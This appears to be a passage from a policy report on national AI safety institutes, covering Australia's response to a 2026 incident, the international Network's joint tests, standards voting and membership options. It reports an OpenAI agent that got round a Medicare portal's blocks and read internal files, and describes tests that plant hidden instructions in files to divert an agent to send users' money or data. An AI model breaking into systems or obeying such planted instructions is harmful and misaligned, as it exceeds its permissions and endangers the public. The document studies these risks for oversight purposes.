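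Although UK AISI depends on developers, its November letter to Burnham questioned current safety techniques. He cited the letter in parliament, so the institute's work also helps people who want stricter rules. An institute probably gives ministers who want to regulate better evidence, though it also gives reluctant ministers a better excuse not to act. A government worried about that excuse can write the institute into a law that also sets out companies' duties, as South Korea did.

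### What happened when an AI agent broke into an Australian government website

Governments often justify an institute by saying it could give them early warning. Australia had an institute and a seat in the Network when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a website of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in 2026.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research public spending on medicine. After failing to get unpublished data from another health agency, the agent turned to a Medicare portal that provides statistics for researchers. It got around the portal's blocks on some of its requests. It read internal file names and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles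 calling the effects "relatively minor".

The dates below come largely from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). They are in Australian time, which is why some accounts date the breach to 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
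| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learn of the breach | 92 |
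| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for a regulator and mandatory safeguards | 144 |

The institute gave no early warning of this breach and learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email, at about the same time as the prime minister's office. Albanese ordered an investigation into why the government's systems had also failed to detect the agent (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

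An older institute would probably have missed the breach too, not just Australia's, which was only months old. Institutes test the models that companies give them, usually shortly before release. This agent was an unreleased model working inside OpenAI, and the company noticed what the agent had done only when reviewing old records. Narayan considers a similar attack on Britain "likely, if not inevitable", even though UK AISI has far more staff and experience.

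An institute could still have shortened the last part of the delay by being the developer's point of contact. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach technical staff. A known contact at the institute would have been an obvious choice, and its staff could have alerted ministers the same day. That would have saved about nine of the 92 days. OpenAI's own delays account for most of the rest.

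Diplomatic contact did not help either. Marles met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the company notified the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

The *Policy Advisory* from the government's Protective Security Policy Framework had given agencies a more general warning that frontier AI made old systems and known software flaws more dangerous. It seems to have appeared before the breach, and it applied well to the Medicare portal, a dated system that the government later decided to replace. An institute could give similar advice, but someone in each agency would still have to find the old systems and pay to replace them.

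The case also weakens the argument that companies are open with governments that cannot punish them. Australia had no law requiring OpenAI to report the breach, and the company took at least 29 days to do so after its staff recorded it. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. After the public criticism, OpenAI changed its practice and told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. Political pressure seems to have brought about this change before any new law or test result did.

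### The institute's part in the new Australian rules

The institute had more to do after the breach. The *Terms of Reference*, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on 24 September, names it as one of four bodies that would work with the department on a rapid review. The review covered incident reporting, the duties of AI companies and whether existing law was adequate. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but has not released the full report, so outsiders cannot tell which ideas came from the institute.

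One of the review's recommendations is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese went further when he presented the plans on 10 November. AI companies operating in Australia will have to report security breaches and accept independent checks of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the inquiry they would welcome compulsory reporting.

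A duty to report that fell only on victims, the possibility that worried Polo in Britain, would have changed nothing in this case, because Services Australia had not noticed the breach. A duty on developers would have applied as soon as OpenAI's staff found the records in August, but it would not have helped in June or July, when the company did not know either. HeadTopics reports that companies are expected to receive some protection from penalties if they report promptly, which should make them less inclined to wait until they are certain.

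Australia also plans to separate testing from enforcement. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the AI Safety Institute would carry out independent assessments, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse them. Developers currently face no legal penalty if they refuse an assessment by the institute.

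These are still only plans. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027, and parliament could weaken or reject it. Companies may also lobby against the details of a law they support in principle. But the government has changed its position quickly. In April it was relying on existing law and a new institute, and by November it wanted a regulator, mandatory safeguards and possibly a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent harm by their models. A breach of a trusted public service prompted this change after general warnings had failed to.

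Having an institute may have made the response easier to design, because the government could give the testing to an existing body. It is unclear whether that body can do the work. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set clear requirements for the people who will test models and investigate incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked where those people were in the plan.

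## Shaping international standards and test methods from outside

A country that cannot access frontier models before release may still help decide how others test them. Test methods become international through formal standards and through shared practice. Countries vote on formal standards in committees, and countries outside the Network can already take part. Shared practice spreads without a vote when institutes run the same tests, use the same software and follow the same guidance. The Network's members develop much of this practice among themselves.

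### Voting on formal standards

A standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as managing the risks of an AI product. Companies can usually ignore it, but it can become binding when a law refers to it, as Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. The most active forum for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each country sends one organisation, usually its national standards organisation, and each participating country has one vote.

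In August 2024, SC 42 had 39 participating members and 26 observers. Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the Philippines belonged to it without having an AI safety institute. Every jurisdiction with an institute was a participating member except the EU. The AI Office, which represents the EU in the Network, therefore had no vote in SC 42, although European countries vote separately.

The ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rules of procedure, set out how a text becomes a standard. A member proposes a topic, and two-thirds of the participating members that vote must support it. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them must also promise to provide experts for the work. These experts write a draft. The committee then collects comments on it and tries to settle serious objections. Finally, the draft goes to a vote that is also open to ISO and IEC members outside the committee.

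To pass, the draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. If the experts make technical changes after this vote, the draft must pass a final vote with the same thresholds.

Suppose that 36 of the 39 participating members vote, three abstain and no other country takes part. With 27 votes in favour and nine against, the draft passes, because exactly a quarter of the votes are negative, the most allowed. If one more country switches to "no", the draft fails by 26 to 10, with 72 per cent of voters in favour and almost 28 per cent against. One small country could therefore decide a close vote. It could also lose that influence by voting "no" without giving technical reasons, because such votes are not counted. If two of the ten opponents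 did this, the count would become 26 to 8 and the draft would pass.

A country has more influence when its experts attend the working group and write some of the text than it does by voting, even when the vote is close, because the experts settle most of the wording before the vote. It can also propose a topic, which matters because ISO and IEC respond to members' proposals and do not set their own agenda. But at least four other countries would also need to provide experts.

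An institute could advise the national standards organisation on drafts, and its staff could join the working groups as the country's experts. Fort argues this would serve the public interest, because standards organisations tend to have little AI expertise of their own and may rely on companies for it. University researchers could do the same work if someone paid for their time. In 2024 the existing institutes were taking little part in SC 42, so founding one does not automatically strengthen a country's delegation.

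Setting formal standards is also slow, and committees typically revise a standard only every five years. UK AISI's most advanced cyber test stopped being useful sooner than the institute's staff expected, so a standard that prescribed a particular test could be out of date before anyone applied it. Formal standards are more useful for things that change slowly, such as definitions, record-keeping and the steps a company follows after an incident.

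### Three ways to write standards with institutes

Fort compares three groups of countries that could write AI safety standards with help from their institutes, rating each group on responsiveness (how quickly it can write and revise a standard), legitimacy (how widely countries and other interested parties would accept the result) and technical expertise.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
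|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the Seoul Statement of Intent | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, meaning the study of how a model produces its answers |

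These ratings are one researcher's judgements from before the Network's first meeting. SC 42, for example, scored low on expertise because its members are general standards organisations. A country that sent capable specialists would help raise that expertise.

Most outside countries would have a vote only in the third group. Agreements in the first two could still affect them, because Fort expects other countries to copy standards from well-regarded institutes. The first group could also submit its finished text to SC 42. Outside countries could then vote on the text and suggest changes, but other governments would already have written it to suit themselves.

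Fort does not treat the three groups as alternatives. A country could work on definitions in SC 42 while a smaller group agreed on thresholds. So far, though, the Network has concentrated on how to measure models and has not agreed on how much risk is acceptable.

### What the Network tested

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten members in the Network's three published joint tests and found no published exercise after July 2025.

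| Joint test | Led by | Models tested | Languages | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Included Swahili and Yoruba | A first comparison of test methods |
| February 2025, language tests | Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Ten | Safeguards against harmful requests |
| July 2025 | Singapore and the United Kingdom | Two models acting as agents in Singapore's part | English and eight others in Singapore's part | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, and cyberattacks |

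The first testing exercise was a trial run. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that members wanted to find out where their methods differed, not to learn anything new about the model's safety.

The second was more ambitious. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Farsi, Malay, Telugu and Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking. Singapore's institute ran them on both models. A third model graded the answers, and then speakers of each language graded them again.

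People judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by up to about 10 to 15 per cent. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some of the other languages.

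The automated grader also made mistakes. Its grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It was often too lenient with answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model mentioned legal problems but also explained what the test would require. The automated grader accepted this answer, but the human reviewer rejected it.

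Testers found some faults in the test only because they had local knowledge. Canada's team found that one prompt about violating T. S. Eliot's copyright made no sense in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016, so a model that helped the user would have done nothing wrong. Translating the prompt correctly could not have solved this, because the law was different.

These percentages are rough because the institutes ran the tests only once in each language and had few human graders. They also did not disclose which model got which score, so customers could not use the results to choose the safer model.

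The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which an agent could use simulated tools, for instance to read a file. In some tasks, the user openly asked for help with a crime. In others, the user made a harmless request, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else. A safe agent would carry out the harmless request and ignore the hidden instruction.

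Drawing on lessons from the previous round, the organisers used two automated graders instead of one and asked the human graders for more detail about each answer. This is some of the clearest evidence that work on a joint test can change the Network's methods, although everyone who suggested these changes came from a member institute.

### Who decided how the tests worked

Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks in the third exercise, including some on phishing and impersonation. Its staff also translated material, graded answers in Kiswahili and are among the report's authors. Kenya therefore added risks that mattered to it, but Singapore's institute ran the tasks on its own platform and set the scoring method.

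In all three exercises, according to Adan and colleagues, the institutes that led a test typically also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the third. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of them.

Canada is a rich country, which suggests that money was not the only reason. It may have preferred to contribute languages and analysis, and Kenya may have made the same choice. The published reports do not show how members divided the work, and an institute may have run tests that nobody described.

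Adan and colleagues treat the Kenyan team as an AI safety institute with permanent staff and a mandate of several years, although press coverage of Kenya's AI policy leaves it unclear whether the institute exists. They found no public evidence that the team has its own computing power. Without that, the team would have trouble repeating the fraud tests on a newer model, even though it wrote some of those tests.

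A country should therefore not expect membership in the Network to give it control over test methods. But membership did allow Kenya to contribute tasks, and the reports on the second and third exercises list only Network members as participants. An institute outside the Network could write equally good fraud tasks, but it would have to persuade a member to include them.

### The first best-practice guidance

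In July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance for people who test AI models. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in which a program, often another model, grades the answers. It is for third-party evaluators, the outside testers governments and businesses will need when they decide how to use AI. The document is free to read, whereas ISO and IEC sell most of their standards.

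Suppose an institute wants to know how well chatbots answer health questions in Swahili. Under the guidance, it first defines what it is measuring, since recalling medical facts and giving safe advice are different abilities. It then looks for a benchmark, a ready-made set of questions with a way of scoring the answers. It has to check that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard, and that they are unlikely to be in the chatbots' training data.

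Next, the institute refines its prompts, because a badly worded prompt may make a capable model look weak. It should not do this on the questions it uses for the final score, or it may end up with wording that works only for those questions. The guidance suggests setting aside two to five questions for early experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for improving the prompts and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. With 500 questions, that could mean 5, 370 and 125.

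During the test, the institute should keep full records of the questions, answers and settings so that others can check the result. It should also compare a sample of the automated grades with human ones, and read some of the answers to see whether the model found the solutions online or behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested.

The guidance would help a new institute avoid common mistakes, but it leaves out much of what governments worry about, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model makes people better at harmful tasks. It also does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. AISI says members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance, so an outside country that already has useful results on agents could offer them while members are still deciding what to recommend.

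The members have not agreed on one question in the guidance that is especially relevant to poorer countries: which steps an evaluator should put first when it cannot afford them all. France's institute suggests starting from the decision the test will inform and running small, cheap tests first. A small institute could provide evidence by reporting whether each shortcut it took changed its results.

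US methods strongly influenced the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US standards agency, and refers readers there for details at most steps. It says Australia also contributed, through its institute. But it does not say which country wrote or changed which passage, so readers cannot tell from the text how much influence the smaller members had.

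Members have also published articles under their own names. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing whole applications as well as the models inside them, because people use the applications. An outside institute can publish a similar article, but Singapore's grew out of a discussion among the Network's directors in San Diego, so it had interested readers from the start.

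### What an outsider would not be told

The institutes publish much of what they agree on. A seat in the network is more valuable if members also share unpublished information with each other. In November 2024 they committed to sharing research, test results and technical tools with each other "as appropriate", which left each institute free to decide what to share.

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes that the British and American institutes decide what to share by sorting information according to two main risks. A leak could help criminals or rival states, and companies could stop trusting an institute that passed on their secrets.

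| Proposed treatment | Kind of information | What an outside country would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the Network by default | Evaluation and risk management standards, testing software, definitions of AI incidents, advice on building an institute | Little, if the institutes also publish it |
| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts of what models will be able to do, test results after a model's release | Potentially a lot, if members receive it in confidence |
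| Do not share with the Network by default | Results before a model's release, access to unreleased models, companies' technical secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Nothing that members would normally receive |

Outside countries lose least in the first row, because they can already download the British testing software and read the Network's guidance. They may still miss practical advice, such as how another institute recruited its first specialists, unless they ask for it directly.

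A seat could matter most for the second row. A public report may say that a model helped with a cyberattack without explaining how testers got it to do so. A member that knew the method could try it on other models, while an outsider would have to work it out alone, which could take weeks and might fail. Forecasts shared in confidence could also help members prepare tests for abilities that models do not yet have.

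As the last row shows, Thurnherr would withhold the most sensitive information from Network members too, so countries should expect less from a seat. Trusted allies could still receive some of that information through bilateral arrangements, so an outside country with close ties to London might learn more than a member without such ties.

This is only a proposal, and the British and American institutes may in practice share more or less than Thurnherr recommends. A government that wants to join the Network for the information should ask current members what they have received.

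### Influence through software

UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, is a more open way for British methods to reach other countries. It is open source, so anyone can use and change the code. It sends questions to a model, handles errors and records the results. It also comes with many public benchmarks, which a new institute will probably use before looking for others.

NAAIMES gives Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples of software that makes tests easier to repeat. Some national institutes already use Inspect. The guidance gives no figures for how widely people use either program, so it is better evidence that the institutes value these programs than that either has become a world standard. An institute can also use Inspect with its own questions and reach conclusions that UK AISI would not share.

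Singapore shows how much a small country can influence test methods. Its institute ran the language tests on Moonshot, put the questions there for anyone to use, and wrote the instructions for human graders and a program for calculating the scores. Its market is much smaller than that of the United States or the EU, so its influence must have come mostly from this work. But Singapore was a founding member of the Network and had an institute from the start. An outsider that published a program of similar quality would still have to persuade others to use it.

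Adding to existing software may be easier. A country could translate a benchmark, correct the cultural mistakes and publish it in a form that works with Inspect or Moonshot. Evaluators elsewhere could then test models in that language without finding native speakers. The country would change what they test without needing anyone's vote or a seat in the Network.

### Tests in neglected languages

The large institutes need help checking automated graders in some languages. Adan and colleagues report that the graders in the third joint test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no seat in the Network, although it has far more speakers of Telugu and Hindi than any member country. An Indian institute could compare the graders' judgements with those of native speakers and show where the graders fail.

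There is also evidence that the problem extends beyond the Network's own tests. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Singapore tested AI systems in ten Asia-Pacific languages with participants from nine countries. People got round the safeguards more often in the regional languages than in English. Only four of the Network's members (Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) are in Asia or Oceania, so the exercise probably included several countries outside the Network. They could contribute because Singapore organised a separate project.

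Developing test methods does not always require an institute. Researchers at universities in Singapore and Abu Dhabi built a safety test for Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, described in *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025). They found serious gaps in leading multilingual models' safeguards in conversation, question answering and writing tasks. African researchers have built AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, but it adapts many of its tasks from English. A low score may therefore reflect a task poorly suited to the language rather than a model weak in that language.

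Adan and colleagues studied 12 evaluation projects concerned with Africa, including Kenya's part in two of the joint tests. All relied on temporary resources, such as research grants or free computing credits from technology companies. AfroBench used credits from two providers, and a similar project called IrokoBench needed five sources. When the credits run out, the researchers may be unable to test the next model. They may also hesitate to criticise a company whose credits they need.

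Two projects had more independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda paid for its computing with a foundation grant, while the SAfriSenti project in South Africa used its university's hardware and rented some computing power. Both controlled their tests and could publish what they found. But neither had secured computing power beyond the current project, so their independence could be temporary.

An outside country has a reason to found an institute even where universities already do good work, because its staff could repeat the same tests whenever a widely used model changed and keep records that show whether safeguards were improving. A university team with secure funding for several years could do this too. Whoever does the work needs control over the computing power as well as the questions. In the African projects, researchers who designed a test but depended on others to run it were at most partly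 independent.

### What each kind of country can change

| Decision | Network member | Outside country with an institute | Outside country without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a formal standard passes | One vote in SC 42 if it participates | The same | The same |
| The wording of a formal standard | Institute staff can help draft it | The same | University or company experts can help draft it |
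| The content of the Network's joint tests | Can contribute tasks and languages; the leading institutes set most of the method | Can offer material through a member | Researchers can publish material for members to use |
| The Network's guidance | Can help write it | Can publish evidence for members to consider | Researchers can do the same |
| Public software and language tests | Can contribute and repeat tests regularly | The same, if it has computing power | Researchers can contribute while their funding lasts |

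An institute helps most with work that has to continue for years, because it can supply people who know the subject well enough to improve an SC 42 draft and who will still be there when the committee revises it. An institute does not give the country's vote in SC 42 more weight or bring the country into the Network's discussions.

There is little evidence that any of this changes what AI companies do. The published joint tests show that members contributed tasks and corrected each other's methods, but they do not link any change in a commercial model to the results. The second report does not disclose which model had which score, so outsiders cannot check whether the weaker one improved. The language tests from universities reveal gaps in safeguards but do not show that developers closed them. An outside institute could begin to find out whether its tests have an effect by sending its results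 to a developer and repeating the test on the next version. Even if the model improved, the institute would need the developer to explain what prompted the change.

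## Whether a national body leads to a seat in the Network or to a rival camp

An institute outside the Network needs a member's help to get its material into a joint test, so a government that founds an institute may hope to gain a seat. The Network has published no admission rules, though researchers proposed some in 2024. The experience of India and China gives some idea of how much an institute helps an outside country.

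### Full, associate or observer status

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three kinds of membership shortly before the Network's first meeting. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published the paper.

| Status | Who would qualify | What they could do | What they would contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
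| Core member | Countries with an established institute or an equivalent national body | Vote, lead working groups and use everything the members share | Work on all activities and help run the Network, for example by hosting meetings |
| Associate member | Countries whose governments have only begun to work on AI safety | Join working groups, use some shared material and follow decisions without a vote | Work in the groups and share relevant information |
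| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Join particular working groups or projects | Expert advice |

Under this plan, founding an institute could turn an associate member into a core member with a vote. But a ministry with a few AI specialists could join the working groups without an institute, and much of the technical work would happen in those groups.

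Having an institute would not guarantee core membership either. Core members would see everything the others shared, so they would need strong cybersecurity. Adan, Guest and Araujo also suggest associate status for countries that do serious safety work but that existing members distrust, with China as the main example. They propose giving the best-developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, permanent places in a small secretariat and rotating one to three other core members through the remaining places.

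The plan does not encourage every country to build an institute. Adan, Guest and Araujo think it might be wasteful for countries to build one just to join the Network, and mention regional institutes as an alternative (one has since been proposed for Africa).

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington research organisation CSIS, also favours a larger Network but warns of drawbacks. Ten members can agree on a test method faster than forty. Members with little expertise also take up the others' time. In the joint language tests, for example, Singapore's institute ran the prompts for everyone, so each new member with a language to test but no computing power would have added to its work.

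CSIS suggests that applicants could first show a minimum level of expertise and capacity. Other interested countries could work with the Network through organisations such as the OECD or the G20. CSIS also wants members' influence in the Network to depend on how much money, time and expertise they contribute, so a small new institute would have little say even if it had a seat.

### Who has been let in so far

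The Network has not announced that it adopted either plan. In 2024 its members worked by consensus or chose which projects to join.

Some of the Network's meetings include non-members. The AI Security Institute reports that researchers and companies took part in technical workshops in San Diego in 2025, and that industry leaders and civil society organisations attended the Seoul meeting in 2026. These groups already have something like observer status. A specialist from an outside country could ask to be invited to such a meeting, which would cost much less than founding an institute.

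It is unclear whether any government has applied for a seat since 2024. Germany plans to join and may become the first country to build an institute and then enter the Network. Until then, the evidence about admission comes from the founding members, several of which had no institute, and from the countries that have stayed outside.

### India's institute

India signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not among the governments that announced the Network. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, June 2024) argued that an institute would keep India involved in international talks on AI safety. Mohanty and Bharadwaj also expected companies to support one, because good national testing could make heavy regulation less necessary and help Indian products meet foreign requirements.

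The government then asked companies, universities, civil society and international organisations how an institute should work, according to its reply in the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Several participants wanted a central office to coordinate partners around the country, with specialists in fields such as farming and health care, according to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*.

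India's government chose a similar "hub and spoke" model when it announced the institute in January 2025 (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025). The hub assigns projects to universities, research institutes and companies. Each partner sets up its own "cell" to carry them out, according to IndiaAI's call for partners. The work includes research on safe AI for use in India, training, and preparing the country for the next generation of systems.

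This model lets India use existing laboratories instead of hiring a large staff. But foreign institutes need someone at the centre who can answer questions and make commitments, and India has been slow to appoint that person. The ministry didn't advertise for a director until May 2026, more than a year after the announcement.

Official accounts differ on whether India's institute exists yet. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already working. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that in October Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme responsible for the institute, said that 13 projects were in place and that more would follow once the institute was formally constituted. Both accounts could be true if the partners are doing research while the central body still lacks a legal form. India's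 absence from the Network is therefore weak evidence of how the Network would treat a working institute.

The Indian institute has had no visible influence on international test methods. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained at the same event that India had not produced any AI safety benchmarks. In the Hindustan Times article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, Rudra Chaudhuri warns that India risks becoming a "rule-taker", a country that has to follow rules others wrote. He argues that India has a voice in most of the forums where governments discuss AI standards but cannot support its position with its own measurements.

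India got that voice without a working institute. It hosted the AI Impact Summit in 2026, where it also joined Pax Silica, a US-led technology coalition, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). India's large market and standing among developing countries probably helped.

Four Indian agencies, including the computer emergency team Cert-In and the cybercrime centre, got access to Claude Mythos when Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing (Aryan, 2026, *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models*). They lost it when the US restricted foreign access. In July, Cert-In was practising on models that an Indian official thought had 60 to 70 per cent of the frontier models' capability, while the government negotiated with Washington and the companies. These agencies had obtained a model that India's safety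 institute did not receive for testing, so a government that mainly wants to protect its networks may not need an institute to get access.

### China's association and the new organisation in Shanghai

China had no national institute when the Network first met. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Elmgren and Guest give several reasons. Beijing and Shanghai each had a local body that hoped to become the national one. Chinese leaders might also have disliked copying a British and American idea. And they could not be sure of an invitation, so they risked founding an institute to join the Network and then being publicly refused. A published admission rule would have reduced that risk.

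In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The association brings existing organisations together to exchange research and represent China in international discussions. It did not start out as one large testing laboratory like UK AISI.

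China's association gives foreign institutes an obvious contact. Before it existed, according to Elmgren and Guest, they had to work out for themselves which Chinese organisations had expertise and authority. But the association has not brought China a seat in the Network, and the main obstacle is probably political. Existing members worry about sharing sensitive information with a rival, and a better-organised Chinese institute would not remove that worry.

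Chinese researchers can influence testing without a seat in the Network. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and a benchmark that includes tests of whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The Beijing institute hosted UK AISI for a meeting in October 2024. All of this happened before the association existed, so none of it can be credited to the association.

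The same is true of China's most important diplomatic success on AI safety. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks. The association may have advised Chinese officials, but the two presidents made the agreement. The United States has reason to talk to China because Chinese companies build advanced models, whatever kind of safety institute China has.

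China has also helped create another place for countries to meet, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its founding members signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will follow the principles of the UN Charter.

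The Shanghai organisation competes with the Network for governments' attention, but it promotes international cooperation on AI in general, whereas the Network compares test methods. Ethiopia joined the Shanghai organisation when its technology minister signed the agreement, and did not need an institute to do so. Nothing in the Network's public statements bars members of the Shanghai organisation from joining. Chaudhuri counts the Shanghai organisation among the forums that matter to India, alongside the American-led Pax Silica.

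An institute that worked closely with both sides could still have trouble getting sensitive information. American or British testers, for example, might not tell it how they got a model to plan a cyberattack, for fear that Chinese partners would learn the method. A country that wants to work with both could start with less sensitive projects, such as safety tests in its own languages.

### EU countries with an institute of their own

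Most EU member states are represented in the Network only through the European Commission. France also has its own seat, so the Commission's membership doesn't rule out a national one.

National institutes could give the EU expertise that the Commission lacks. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, so a German institute could work with German intelligence agencies in ways the Commission cannot. A Latvian team could check whether safeguards work in Latvian. The institutes could pass serious findings to the AI Office for enforcement.

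A national institute might contradict the AI Office. Suppose the AI Office is investigating a model's safeguards when a national institute publishes a report that finds them adequate. The developer would use the report in its defence, even if the two bodies had tested different versions of the model. The institutes could reduce this risk by agreeing on methods with the AI Office and showing it their results before publication.

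More European seats could also annoy other members. If Germany, Italy and Spain joined, Europeans other than the British would hold five of 13 seats, while Africa would still have one and South America none. The extra seats would give the Europeans more speakers, who might disagree with each other in public, but no voting advantage, because the Network works by consensus.

EU governments already take different positions on AI diplomacy, independently of national institutes. When Finland published the call for control of frontier models on 21 September 2026, the Commission and eight member states had signed it, but France had not. In Paris seven weeks later, France, Finland and the Netherlands signed the declaration, but the Commission did not. A shared European position depends mainly on what leaders decide, though disagreement between institutes would make it harder to reach.

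### How security certifiers and medicines inspectors admit outsiders

Other international networks have ways to test whether a newcomer is competent. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which has about 30 member countries, covers security certificates for products such as smart cards and firewalls. A manufacturer can have a product examined in one country and use the certificate in many others. "Authorizing" members issue certificates that the others recognise, while "consuming" members only recognise them.

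A country can join as a consuming member without its own laboratory if the existing members agree. If it wants to issue certificates, it sets up a certification body and approves laboratories to carry out the tests. Experts from existing members then study its procedures and watch it take real products through the process, which they call shadow certification. If the experts are satisfied, the members can agree to recognise its certificates. Members recheck one another every few years. India gained this recognition in 2013, so it has experience of earning a place in a technical network.

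The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) brings together more than 50 authorities that inspect medicine factories. An applicant answers a long questionnaire and submits its laws, procedures and training records. Assessors from member authorities examine these, then visit the applicant and accompany its inspectors to factories. The applicant corrects any weaknesses before the PIC/S committee decides whether to admit it. The process can take up to six years. An authority that doubts it is ready can first look for gaps in a pre-accession stage. The US Food and Drug Administration applied in 2005 and joined in 2011.

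The Network could adapt these methods. An applicant might repeat one of the joint tests on an open-weight model while staff from two member institutes observed. The observers could check how the applicant wrote its prompts, kept its records and graded the answers. The applicant would have to explain any differences between its results and the members' results. It would not need access to anyone's unreleased model, and its country's finance ministry would know what the institute needed to be able to do.

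But the older systems judge applicants against agreed standards. The Common Criteria contain a detailed catalogue of security requirements, and PIC/S inspectors use a shared guide to good manufacturing practice. The Network's only guidance so far doesn't cover AI agents, so its members would have little basis for rejecting an applicant that tests agents differently.

Members of the older systems also have more to gain from admitting a competent outsider than the Network's members do. Recognising each other's certificates saves manufacturers from repeating expensive tests, and medicines inspectors can use each other's work to decide which factories to visit. The Network's members issue no certificates and have not promised to rely on one another's results, so a developer that has passed tests in Singapore cannot use those results to refuse a test in South Korea.

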